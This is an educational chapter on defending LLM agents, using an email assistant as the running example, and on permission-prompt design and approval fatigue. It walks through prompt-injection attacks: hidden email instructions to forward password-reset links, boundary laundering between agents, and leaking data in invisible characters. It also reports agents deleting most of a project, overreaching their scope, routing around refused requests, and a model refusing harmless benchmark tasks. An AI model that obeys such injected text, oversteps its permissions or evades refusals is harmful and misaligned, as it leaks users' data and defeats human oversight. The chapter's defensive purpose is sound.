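STRIDE is a poor guide to ordinary human error. A well-meaning user under no pressure can still let a false invoice through. Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, proposes a way to analyse such failures. The designer first lists every point where security depends on a person, then automates those tasks where possible, works out how people might fail at the rest, and finds ways to support them. If people still fail too often, the designer reconsiders automation, including imperfect methods rejected the first time.

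To find the likely failures, Cranor follows a message, such as a warning, from the system to the person's response. The designer asks:

- Could an attacker, a technical fault or a distraction keep the message from arriving as intended?
- Does the person notice it, and pay attention for long enough?
- Do they understand it and know what to do?
- Do they believe it, and care enough to act?
- Are they capable of the action, and can they tell whether it worked?
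- If they do act, is their behaviour so predictable that an attacker could exploit it?

Cranor applied the questions to the warnings that web browsers of the time gave about phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. One warning in Internet Explorer appeared a few seconds after the page loaded and vanished if the user typed anything, so people could dismiss it without seeing it. In a separate study of simulated toolbar warnings, 25% of participants said they had not noticed them, even though they had been told to look for them. Other people saw a warning but thought the site had a temporary fault, so they kept clicking the link in the email and were protected only because the browser kept blocking the page.

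These failures need different remedies. A more prominent warning helps people who missed the original, but not those who misunderstood it. Suppose the email assistant displays "New account details for this payee". A user may miss the notice among a dozen others, or may read it and conclude that the plumber has changed banks. The designer could address that misunderstanding by adding an instruction to phone the plumber on a number the user already has.

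Cranor prefers to take people out of security tasks whenever software can do better, which may seem to conflict with human-centred design. She argues that people often fail at these tasks, while automated components are generally more accurate and predictable and don't get tired or bored. Early antivirus programs asked users what to do about every virus, and later ones dealt with it automatically. But she also accepts that people sometimes know things software doesn't. For the plumber's invoice, the designer can have software compare the account numbers, because it does this more reliably than the user, and ask the user whether a plumber came, because the user may be the only one who knows.

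The framework covers people who are not attacking the system, and Cranor recommends conventional threat modelling for attackers. She describes the framework as a checklist rather than a precise model of how people think, and says that researchers still need to test whether it is useful to security engineers.

### Ranking the email assistant's threats

A team that follows the procedure will find more threats than it can deal with at once. Ditz and colleagues suggest estimating how easy each threat is to exploit and how much damage it could do. The table scores likelihood and damage from 1 to 5 for the crude version of the assistant, which acts without asking anyone. Only the user-error row assumes the designer has added an approval step. The scores are illustrative estimates, and the rows are sorted by damage, then by likelihood.

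| Threat | Category | Likelihood | Damage | Possible first countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email causes the assistant to forward password-reset messages | Information disclosure | 4 | 5 | Keep those messages out of its reach |
| An added tool gains use of the bank account | Elevation of privilege | 2 | 5 | Give each tool only the access it needs |
| A thief uses credentials from the developer's server to act as its users | Spoofing | 1 | 5 | Store credentials that expire quickly |
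| A false invoice arrives in the plumber's name | Spoofing | 4 | 4 | Compare the account number with the last one paid |
| The user approves a wrong payment without reading it | None: human error | 4 | 4 | Delay first payments to new accounts |
| A false note changes the landlord's bank details | Tampering | 2 | 4 | Let only the user edit bank details |
| The assistant deletes the record of what it did | Repudiation | 2 | 3 | Keep a log it cannot alter |
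| An endless loop runs up charges | Denial of service | 3 | 2 | Set a daily spending limit |

Many organisations multiply the two scores. That would rank credential theft last, with 5 points, below the endless loop with 6, although the thief could empty thousands of accounts. Microsoft argues that multiplication gives false comfort in systems with very many users. If a million people each receive 40 emails a day, a failure that affects one email in a million happens 40 times a day. Microsoft therefore recommends ranking threats by damage and using likelihood to choose the kind of response. People can handle a rare but severe failure case by case, while a frequent one needs an automatic control.

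Either way, the order depends on judgement. Another team that expects users to install many tools might give the added tool a 4 for likelihood, which would raise it to joint first. Similarly, in *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, an attack that wastes a system's computing budget received a higher severity score in one scenario than in the general list because the attacker no longer needed privileged access. Scores can also vary when nothing about the system has changed. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), a study of a standard severity scale, mentions an expert's account of someone who scored the same vulnerability twice, with no new information, and got different results.

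The list of threats depends on who draws it up and how. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with the car industry, compared a team using STRIDE, which documented 27 threats, with a team using a variant designed to produce fewer, which documented 13. The researchers judged that 15 of the 27 lacked enough information to assess, leaving 12 confirmed threats against the other team's 13. Because only one team used each method, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the people, but it suggests that a longer list is not necessarily more thorough. A team can make its list easier to challenge by writing the reason beside each score, and should review the list whenever the assistant gains a new tool.

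## Limiting what the system can do without asking

One measure suggested in the table of threats to the email assistant is to keep password-reset messages out of the assistant's reach, which works even if a stranger's email fools the model completely. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to whole systems. They doubt that anyone can soon make a language model immune to misleading text, since computer-vision researchers have worked on adversarial inputs for over a decade without solving the problem. They propose securing the system around the model instead. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

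One example attack shows how several designs differ. Suppose the user has asked the assistant to send a colleague, Anna, a summary of the day's email every evening. One of today's emails is the stranger's question about an old invoice, with a hidden instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages to the stranger.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under least privilege, the evening task can read the day's email, except password-reset messages, and send one message to Anna. It has no access to the bank. The model may still act on the hidden instruction, but the search tool returns no reset messages and the sending tool accepts only Anna's address. The drawback is that the assistant can't find a reset link when the user wants one.

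One automatic way to decide which tools a task needs is to have the model choose them before it reads anything untrusted. The software then switches off the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 20 against the one with fewer tools. The method can't stop an attack that needs the same tools as the task. For example, an assistant that has to search and send email could still be tricked into forwarding a password reset link.

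A tool can also do more than its name suggests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the standard "find" command can run code on the files it finds, so they recommend giving agents a purpose-built tool that only searches.

These limits have to be enforced outside the model, because a misled model may ignore its instructions. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) proposes a design in which only a separate program, called the executor, can send anything. When the agent proposes to email an invoice, a policy engine approves that exact request, including the recipient. If the recipient then changes, the approval no longer matches and the executor refuses to send the email. The agent itself sees only a reference number and a short summary of the invoice, so it has less to leak. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o mini, the design reduced the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%, but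 it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.10% to 60.82%.

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, networks and programs a system can reach. If the assistant opens a malicious attachment from the stranger's email in a sandbox, the attachment's code cannot reach the rest of the computer. A sandbox without general internet access also prevents the assistant's software from fetching a web address that contains private data. But the assistant has to be able to send email from inside the sandbox, so the sandbox alone doesn't stop it from emailing the reset links. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly point out that when an agent analyses databases, a sandbox contains harmful code, but data can still leak through the agent's normal answers.

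They judge that the sandbox does not make the database agent any less useful. A programming agent would lose much of its usefulness if its sandbox admitted only trusted documentation and code. Sandboxes can also fail, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that keep untrusted text from influencing an agent's decisions. Most of them separate planning the agent's actions from reading that text.

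| Pattern | What it forbids | Usefulness lost | Effect on the stranger's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any request the designer did not foresee | The model never reads it |
| Plan-then-execute | Text read during the task cannot add or change steps | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds | It can distort the summary but cannot add a message to the stranger |
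| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide into independent pieces | It can affect only the answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Tasks where the planning model must react to the text | It can fool only the model without tools |
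| Code-then-execute | The agent cannot depart from a program written before it reads anything untrusted | Tasks with cases the program did not anticipate | It can distort the summary but cannot add a step |
| Context-minimisation | The user's request cannot influence the final answer, because the software removes it first | Answers that reflect the details of the request | Little, because this pattern is for attacks in the user's own request |

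The last pattern is useful when the user is the attacker or has pasted in text from a malicious website. In one example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the request before the model writes its reply.

The losses in the table are judgements based on ten worked examples, not measurements. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from a fixed plan, because strangers' text should rarely determine which actions to take. Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo's tasks supports this. The right actions depended on the content of the data in only 5% of tasks in the setting with email, calendars and files, compared with 44% in banking, where many tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. An assistant that also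 pays bills would therefore lose more from a fixed plan than one that only handles email.

A fixed plan does not control what data goes into each step. Suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to the stranger with the details of the old invoice. The plan is to search the mailbox, write a reply and send it. An attacker needs no other steps to steal data, because the hidden instruction could make the assistant look up other sensitive information and encode it in the reply as invisible characters. Preventing this requires controlling the data as well as the steps.

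### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control means labelling data by source and sensitivity and blocking flows that the labels forbid. One label can list the people who may have written a text, and another the people who may read it. When the assistant combines two texts, $x$ and $y$, it combines their labels as well:

$$\mathrm{writers}(xy) = \mathrm{writers}(x) \cup \mathrm{writers}(y)$$

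$$\mathrm{readers}(xy) = \mathrm{readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{readers}(y)$$

If an assistant summarises a stranger's email together with one from the user's doctor, the summary counts as partly the stranger's work. Only the user may read it, because nobody else was allowed to read both emails.

Costa and colleagues describe two policies that software can check before each action. The first permits a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. The second permits data to leave only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers.

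On its own, the policy on consequential actions stops the attack but also stops the evening summary. Once the stranger's email is in the model's input, everything the model produces counts as untrusted, so it can't send anything, even to Anna. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, solves this by storing the email in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary into another variable. The planning model then sends that variable to Anna. The stranger's email was never in the planning model's input, so its decision to send still counts as trusted.

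Sometimes the planning model needs information from an email, such as whether it proposes a meeting. In FIDES, the quarantined model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A designer may decide to trust such answers, since a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an instruction. The planning model can also open the full text, but its later decisions then count as untrusted.

With the policies switched on, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES. This result depends partly on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, and a designer doesn't have that information in advance. The measured effect on ordinary tasks may be more informative. The table gives the percentage of these tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

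| Setting | No defence | Labels and policies, nothing hidden | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Workplace chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding text recovered some of the lost tasks in three settings. It reduced task completion in travel, where the policies already allowed many tools to run on untrusted input and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES.

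### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, commits to a plan more firmly than FIDES. It combines the code-then-execute pattern with information-flow control. It would handle the evening summary like this:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short Python program that fetches the day's email, has it summarised and sends the summary to Anna.
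2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model without tools writes the summary. The hidden instruction may fool this model.
4. The interpreter keeps track of which data went into the summary. Before sending it, the interpreter checks the security policies, which might forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

The program has no step that sends anything to the stranger, and no email can add one.

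The 2025 review *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that, in the original tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while maintaining comparable task performance. Later tests suggest that it reduces task performance more than this. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the tools in each AgentDojo setting among several agents under a coordinator. They ran CaMeL on every agent but configured no security policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed program alone.

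| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Every model completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, mostly because the model had to write the program before it knew what the data would contain. Fable 5's figures are also lower because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps mistaking the benchmark for a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Among the other models, the rate fell by 13 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 40 for GPT-4.1, so better models seem to cope better with planning in advance.

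In the table, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but these attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large-scale tests with adaptive attackers have found some successful attacks against every frontier model tested. CaMeL could therefore still be useful with GPT-5.5, because a designer who gives up those 13 points gets protection that does not depend on the model recognising the attack.

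*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on CaMeL's security policies halved its task completion in AgentDojo's banking setting.

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. For example, the coordinator might send a separate messaging agent the instruction "Send Anna this summary", followed by the summary. The messaging agent treats the whole message as its user's request, including any hidden instruction copied into the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prevented it by sending instructions and data through separate channels. No attacks succeeded after that, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

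Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking, since it can't know in advance what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out alternatives for many possible situations. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still influence which branch the agent took. For example, the agent could click an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice because its plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices.

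### PRUDENTIA

In FIDES and CaMeL, the model that plans does not know the security policies, so it can choose a blocked route when a permitted one is available. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that tells the model the policies. When an action fails a policy check, the software asks a person to approve it, and the model tries to plan so that this seldom happens.

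Each tool's description includes its policy, and the model can see whether its input still counts as trusted. Before the model opens a hidden text, it has to explain why that is necessary and list the actions it expects to take afterwards.

If any of those actions would require approval, the model can ask the user to endorse the text, which relabels it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, where endorsing the email takes one decision and approving each action takes ten. If no consequential action will follow, the model can open the text without asking. In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. PRUDENTIA determined that it only had to show information, so it opened the texts and finished without interrupting the user.

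Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier studies made secured agents look worse than they are. Those studies compared secured agents that never asked for approval with undefended agents that, in effect, had unlimited approvals. In practice, many products ask before every consequential action because they have no other reliable defence. A fairer measure allows every agent the same number of approvals, $k$:

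$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals each}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 measures how much an agent can do with no human help. Kolluri and colleagues also counted the total number of approvals across all completed tasks.

They compared PRUDENTIA with three other agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks before every consequential action. A second version of it has labels and policies, and asks only when an action fails the check. The third agent is FIDES, with the same approval mechanism added. These are the averages over five runs with GPT-5:

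| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every ten or eleven tasks it completed, while the basic agent needed about three for every four. PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2% against 75.7%). With GPT-4o, FIDES completed more tasks without approval (50.3% against 42.5%). Kolluri and colleagues found that models trained to reason handle the extra complexity better.

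They also used WASP, a benchmark that places attacks in posts on simulated versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. The attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But this was an easy test of planning, because the users only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post. Neither task requires the planning model to read what strangers have written, and FIDES does about as well.

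No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. They also counted approvals only for completed tasks, although in most failed tasks the agent kept attempting actions that failed the policy check. A real user would have had to answer those requests too. An endorsement is also a bigger decision than a single approval, because if the user endorses the stranger's email without noticing the hidden instruction, that instruction becomes trusted.

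The extra planning also costs a little money. By a rough estimate for GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 3.9 US cents using PRUDENTIA, 1.5 using FIDES and 0.4 using the basic agent with labels.

### Fixed limits or flexible ones

The evening summary shows why a designer might want to relax a limit. If each piece of data may go only to the people on its list of readers, the assistant can never send Anna the summary, because she was not a party to the other emails. Kolluri and colleagues tested a looser rule that also lets data leave if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it, so the user's request goes through. But if the day's email includes a password-reset message and the hidden instruction causes the quarantined model to copy the link into the summary, Anna receives the link.

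Fixed limits are predictable. Someone can read a CaMeL program before it runs and know every action it could take, whatever the emails contain. But the assistant can't pay a bill if the program doesn't allow for it, even when the user would have wanted it paid. More flexible systems can open the text, ask a person, or, as in SecureClaw, respond to a refusal by suggesting a safer alternative such as saving a draft. Each of these exceptions makes the assistant more useful but gives attackers something to exploit.

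The right limit also differs between people. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel service and be too lax for someone who never wants to share passport details. CaMeL and FIDES apply the same policies to everyone, while PRUDENTIA lets users override policies case by case.

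A designer can set the limits according to how much harm a mistake would do. For the email assistant, it makes sense to have fixed limits on reset messages and stored bank details, because a leaked link or a wrong payment is hard to undo and most users seldom need help with either. Limits on drafts and appointments can be more flexible, since the user can usually correct mistakes in them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly recommend combining several patterns and building agents for particular applications. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

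### What the guarantees leave out

An action can satisfy every policy and still be harmful. The false invoice in the plumber's name fits a fixed plan to find the invoice, read the account number and pay. The designer could require the account number to come from a trusted source, but that would also block the first payment to any honest tradesman who sends his details by email. Ma and Schmid say that SecureClaw does not ensure that every permitted action is what the user meant.

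In a less obvious case that Costa and colleagues found, a user asked FIDES to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The model classified a large payment as suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The change broke no policy because the amount counted as trusted data.

The guarantees also depend on correct labels. If the designer labels email from the user's colleagues as trusted, an attacker who takes over a colleague's account can give the assistant orders. FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA assume that the tools are trustworthy, so they offer no protection against a parcel-tracking tool whose description contains a malicious instruction.

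Software that tracks labels can miss leaks even when the labels are correct. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable stays the same, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as depending on the balance. The program can then send an email that reveals the balance is high. FIDES leaves a related gap on purpose. It doesn't track what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of actions, because blocking all such clues would make the agent nearly useless. If the agent books a clinic appointment only when a test result is bad, anyone who can see the calendar may guess the result.

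To close gaps like the one in CaMeL, Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that it tracks labels correctly. In AgentDojo's banking setting, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policies, but attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Such a proof can't show that a designer chose the right labels or policies.

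Labels do little to stop the assistant from overreaching. If it misunderstands "clear my diary", the policies let it cancel the appointments because no stranger has influenced its decision. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on the model's own mistakes.

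## Asking people to approve actions

Labels and fixed plans can stop a stranger's email from directing the assistant, but they cannot be used to check whether the user wants to pay this plumber this amount. For decisions like that, designers often use a permission prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse an action before the system takes it. A prompt is easy to build and leaves the choice to the person who bears the consequences. It protects that person only if they read and understand it, and researchers found long before AI agents existed that many people do not.

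### Permissions on Android phones

In 2011, Android phones showed a permission screen once per app, just before installing it. The screen listed what the app could use, such as the camera or contacts, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users about this screen and watched another 25 choose and install apps (*Android Permissions*, 2012).

About 17% of each group looked at the list during an installation. Another 42% of the people in the laboratory didn't know it existed, although they had been accepting such lists since they got the phone. Three others said they had stopped reading the lists.

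People could read the list without understanding it. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The large headings were part of the problem. The permission to place phone calls came under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who thought it let the app make calls. In the laboratory, 9 of 25 people could correctly say whether an app on their own phone could send text messages, which is no better than guessing.

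Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks instead of resources, for example "use your data plan" instead of "full Internet access". They also advised dropping warnings about permissions with no clear risk, because people who see them learn to ignore other warnings. They had no good answer for when to ask for permission. A prompt at installation comes before the user knows what the app will do with the permission, but people also click through prompts that interrupt a task.

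### Choosing which actions need a prompt

Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, argued that a platform should choose the way of asking separately for each permission. They treat human attention as a limited resource, to be spent only on severe consequences. Their procedure has four steps:

1. If the user can easily undo the action, or if abuse of it would only be annoying, allow it automatically. Show which app was responsible, so that the user can reverse the action or remove the app.
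2. If the user normally starts the action or can edit it first, make the permission part of the task. A photo picker, for example, gives an app only the photos that the user selects. The operating system must control the picker, or the app could fake the selection.
3. If the action has to work when the user isn't there, get approval in advance.
4. Otherwise, show a prompt.

When they applied this to 83 smartphone permissions, 55% needed no question, approval for 23% could be part of the task, 6% needed advance approval, and only 16% needed a prompt. The twenty most popular free iPhone apps would have shown an average of one prompt for every four apps. This was an exercise on paper, so it suggests how many prompts a platform could remove, but not whether people would read the rest.

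For the email assistant, the procedure might work out like this:

| Action | Why it matters | How the assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | The user can delete it | It doesn't |
| Attach a file | The user can choose which one | The user picks the file from a list |
| Send a message the user requested | The user can edit it first | It displays the message with a send button |
| Pay the rent overnight | The user is asleep | It gets approval in advance |
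| Pay an invoice from a new sender | The user didn't start it and may not get the money back | It shows a prompt |

Two of the steps need more care with an agent than with a phone app. A phone user starts an action by tapping something, but an agent's model starts nearly every action itself, and the cause may be a stranger's email. The designer should therefore treat an action as the user's own only if software outside the model can trace it to the user's request. It is also harder to judge whether the user can undo an action when the agent is only reading. Opening a file changes nothing, but if the contents reach an outsider, nobody can undo the leak.

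*You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, from Google's Chromium project, gives similar advice to people who build web features. It suggests letting users start the request, asking about a purpose they can judge instead of a technical capability, and granting smaller permissions, such as one-time access or an approximate location. The assistant could likewise ask to read one conversation instead of the whole mailbox.

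### Why people click through browser warnings

It would be easy to conclude that people ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested that belief with records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had displayed to real users. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that the user dismissed to continue to the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
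|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be an imitation that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The 70.2% figure is misleading on its own because users heeded most of the other warnings. Clicking through a warning is also not always a mistake. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, but an SSL warning often meant only that someone had misconfigured a server.

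Part of the difference between the browsers came from which decisions were counted. Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, but Chrome asked again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates were wrong, so its figures left out the cases in which people would have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The repeated warnings may also have made Chrome's users less attentive, but records of ordinary browsing cannot separate that effect from the other causes.

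Results from the earlier laboratory studies varied just as much. Akhawe and Felt report that in a 2009 experiment by Sunshine and colleagues, 90% of participants clicked through Internet Explorer 7's SSL warning on their bank's website, compared with 55% for Firefox 3's. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them to continue.

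Technical expertise may not make people much more likely to heed warnings. Linux users, who tend to be technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The pattern did not hold for every warning, but it is a reason not to assume that programmers will read their coding agents' prompts.

### How people respond to requests from agents

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused files, or could have. They judged that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, some of them the same reports, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. The model contributed to 168 of the 290 and the software around it to 218, so better approval prompts would address only part of the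 problem. People tend to report dramatic failures, so these numbers don't measure how often agents misuse files in ordinary work.

Users who turn on automatic approval are often trying to avoid the prompts. One person switched off an agent's protection against deleting files so the agent could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between approving actions by hand and letting a model decide.

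Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

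Of the respondents, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. That is reasonable for source code but risky for anything secret, because nobody can undo a leak. Respondents recognised part of this risk, since 62% would never give an agent sensitive data and 59% would never give it email or other personal information, even though an email assistant needs that access.

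These are volunteers' reports of their own behaviour, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three permission designs in an experiment and found that participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach.

### What a prompt should show

Even a careful reader may be unable to judge the action a prompt describes. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a script of several commands and included an option never to be asked about that editing command again. A short command such as "python3 setup.py" can be just as hard to judge, because it runs whatever code the file contains.

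The danger may also lie in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor the totals from some invoices and nothing else. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name.

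They tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
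| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quoted the user's instruction, then showed together that the attachment came from the full invoice records and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this broke the rule. Users could open the record of each step behind the statement.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the evidence that organising it helped is weaker. After adjustment, the consequence statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either version. The setting probably made people more suspicious than they would be at home, where far fewer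 than half of an agent's requests are harmful.

The statement has to come from software that records what the agent did, because a misled agent may describe its actions wrongly. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a prompt could not have warned anyone about the violations it missed.

Salerno and colleagues make five recommendations, some of which go beyond the prompt itself:

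- Make the important actions easy to find, instead of showing more of everything. Among the survey respondents, 42% sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning because of fatigue, lack of time or too much information.
- Don't treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only mean that the user was tired or in a hurry.
- Say whether the user can reverse the action and how, and give stronger warnings when they can't.
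- Distinguish what the agent may do from what the user meant. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too.
- Let users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Another interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and found a different way to continue.

They did not build or test a prompt that follows these recommendations. The recommendation about reversibility is the easiest to apply to the email assistant. The prompt "Pay £180 to a new account? You may not be able to get this money back" gives the user more information than "Allow payment?"

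### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that leads people to approve repeated requests without judging them. Even a well-designed approval prompt can cause it if nearly all the requests are harmless, as they usually are.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, of which one is harmful. A filter decides which actions need a prompt. It catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 0.95 harmful actions and 49.9 harmless ones, so the harmful share of the prompts is

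$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.10 \times 499} = \frac{0.95}{50.85} \approx 1.9\%$$

That is about one prompt in 53. The median time for the consequence-based prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, the user would spend 28 minutes a day on prompts, nearly all of it confirming that nothing is wrong.

A better filter helps mainly by raising fewer false alarms. If it caught 99% of harmful actions instead of 95%, about one in 51 prompts would still be for a harmful action. If it flagged 1% of harmless actions instead of 10%, there would be about six prompts a day, and one in six would be for a harmful action.

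A perfectly attentive person would approve 98% of the prompts in this example. That is a reason for caution about the evidence of fatigue that Salerno and colleagues cite, which is that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. To measure fatigue, a designer has to know how many of the *harmful* requests people approve.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when every prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In this model, the reviewer judges the first $C$ requests perfectly. After that, the chance of catching a harmful one falls by two percentage points with each request, down to a minimum of 20%:

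$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of requests so far. If $C$ is 25, the reviewer is down to the minimum by request 65.

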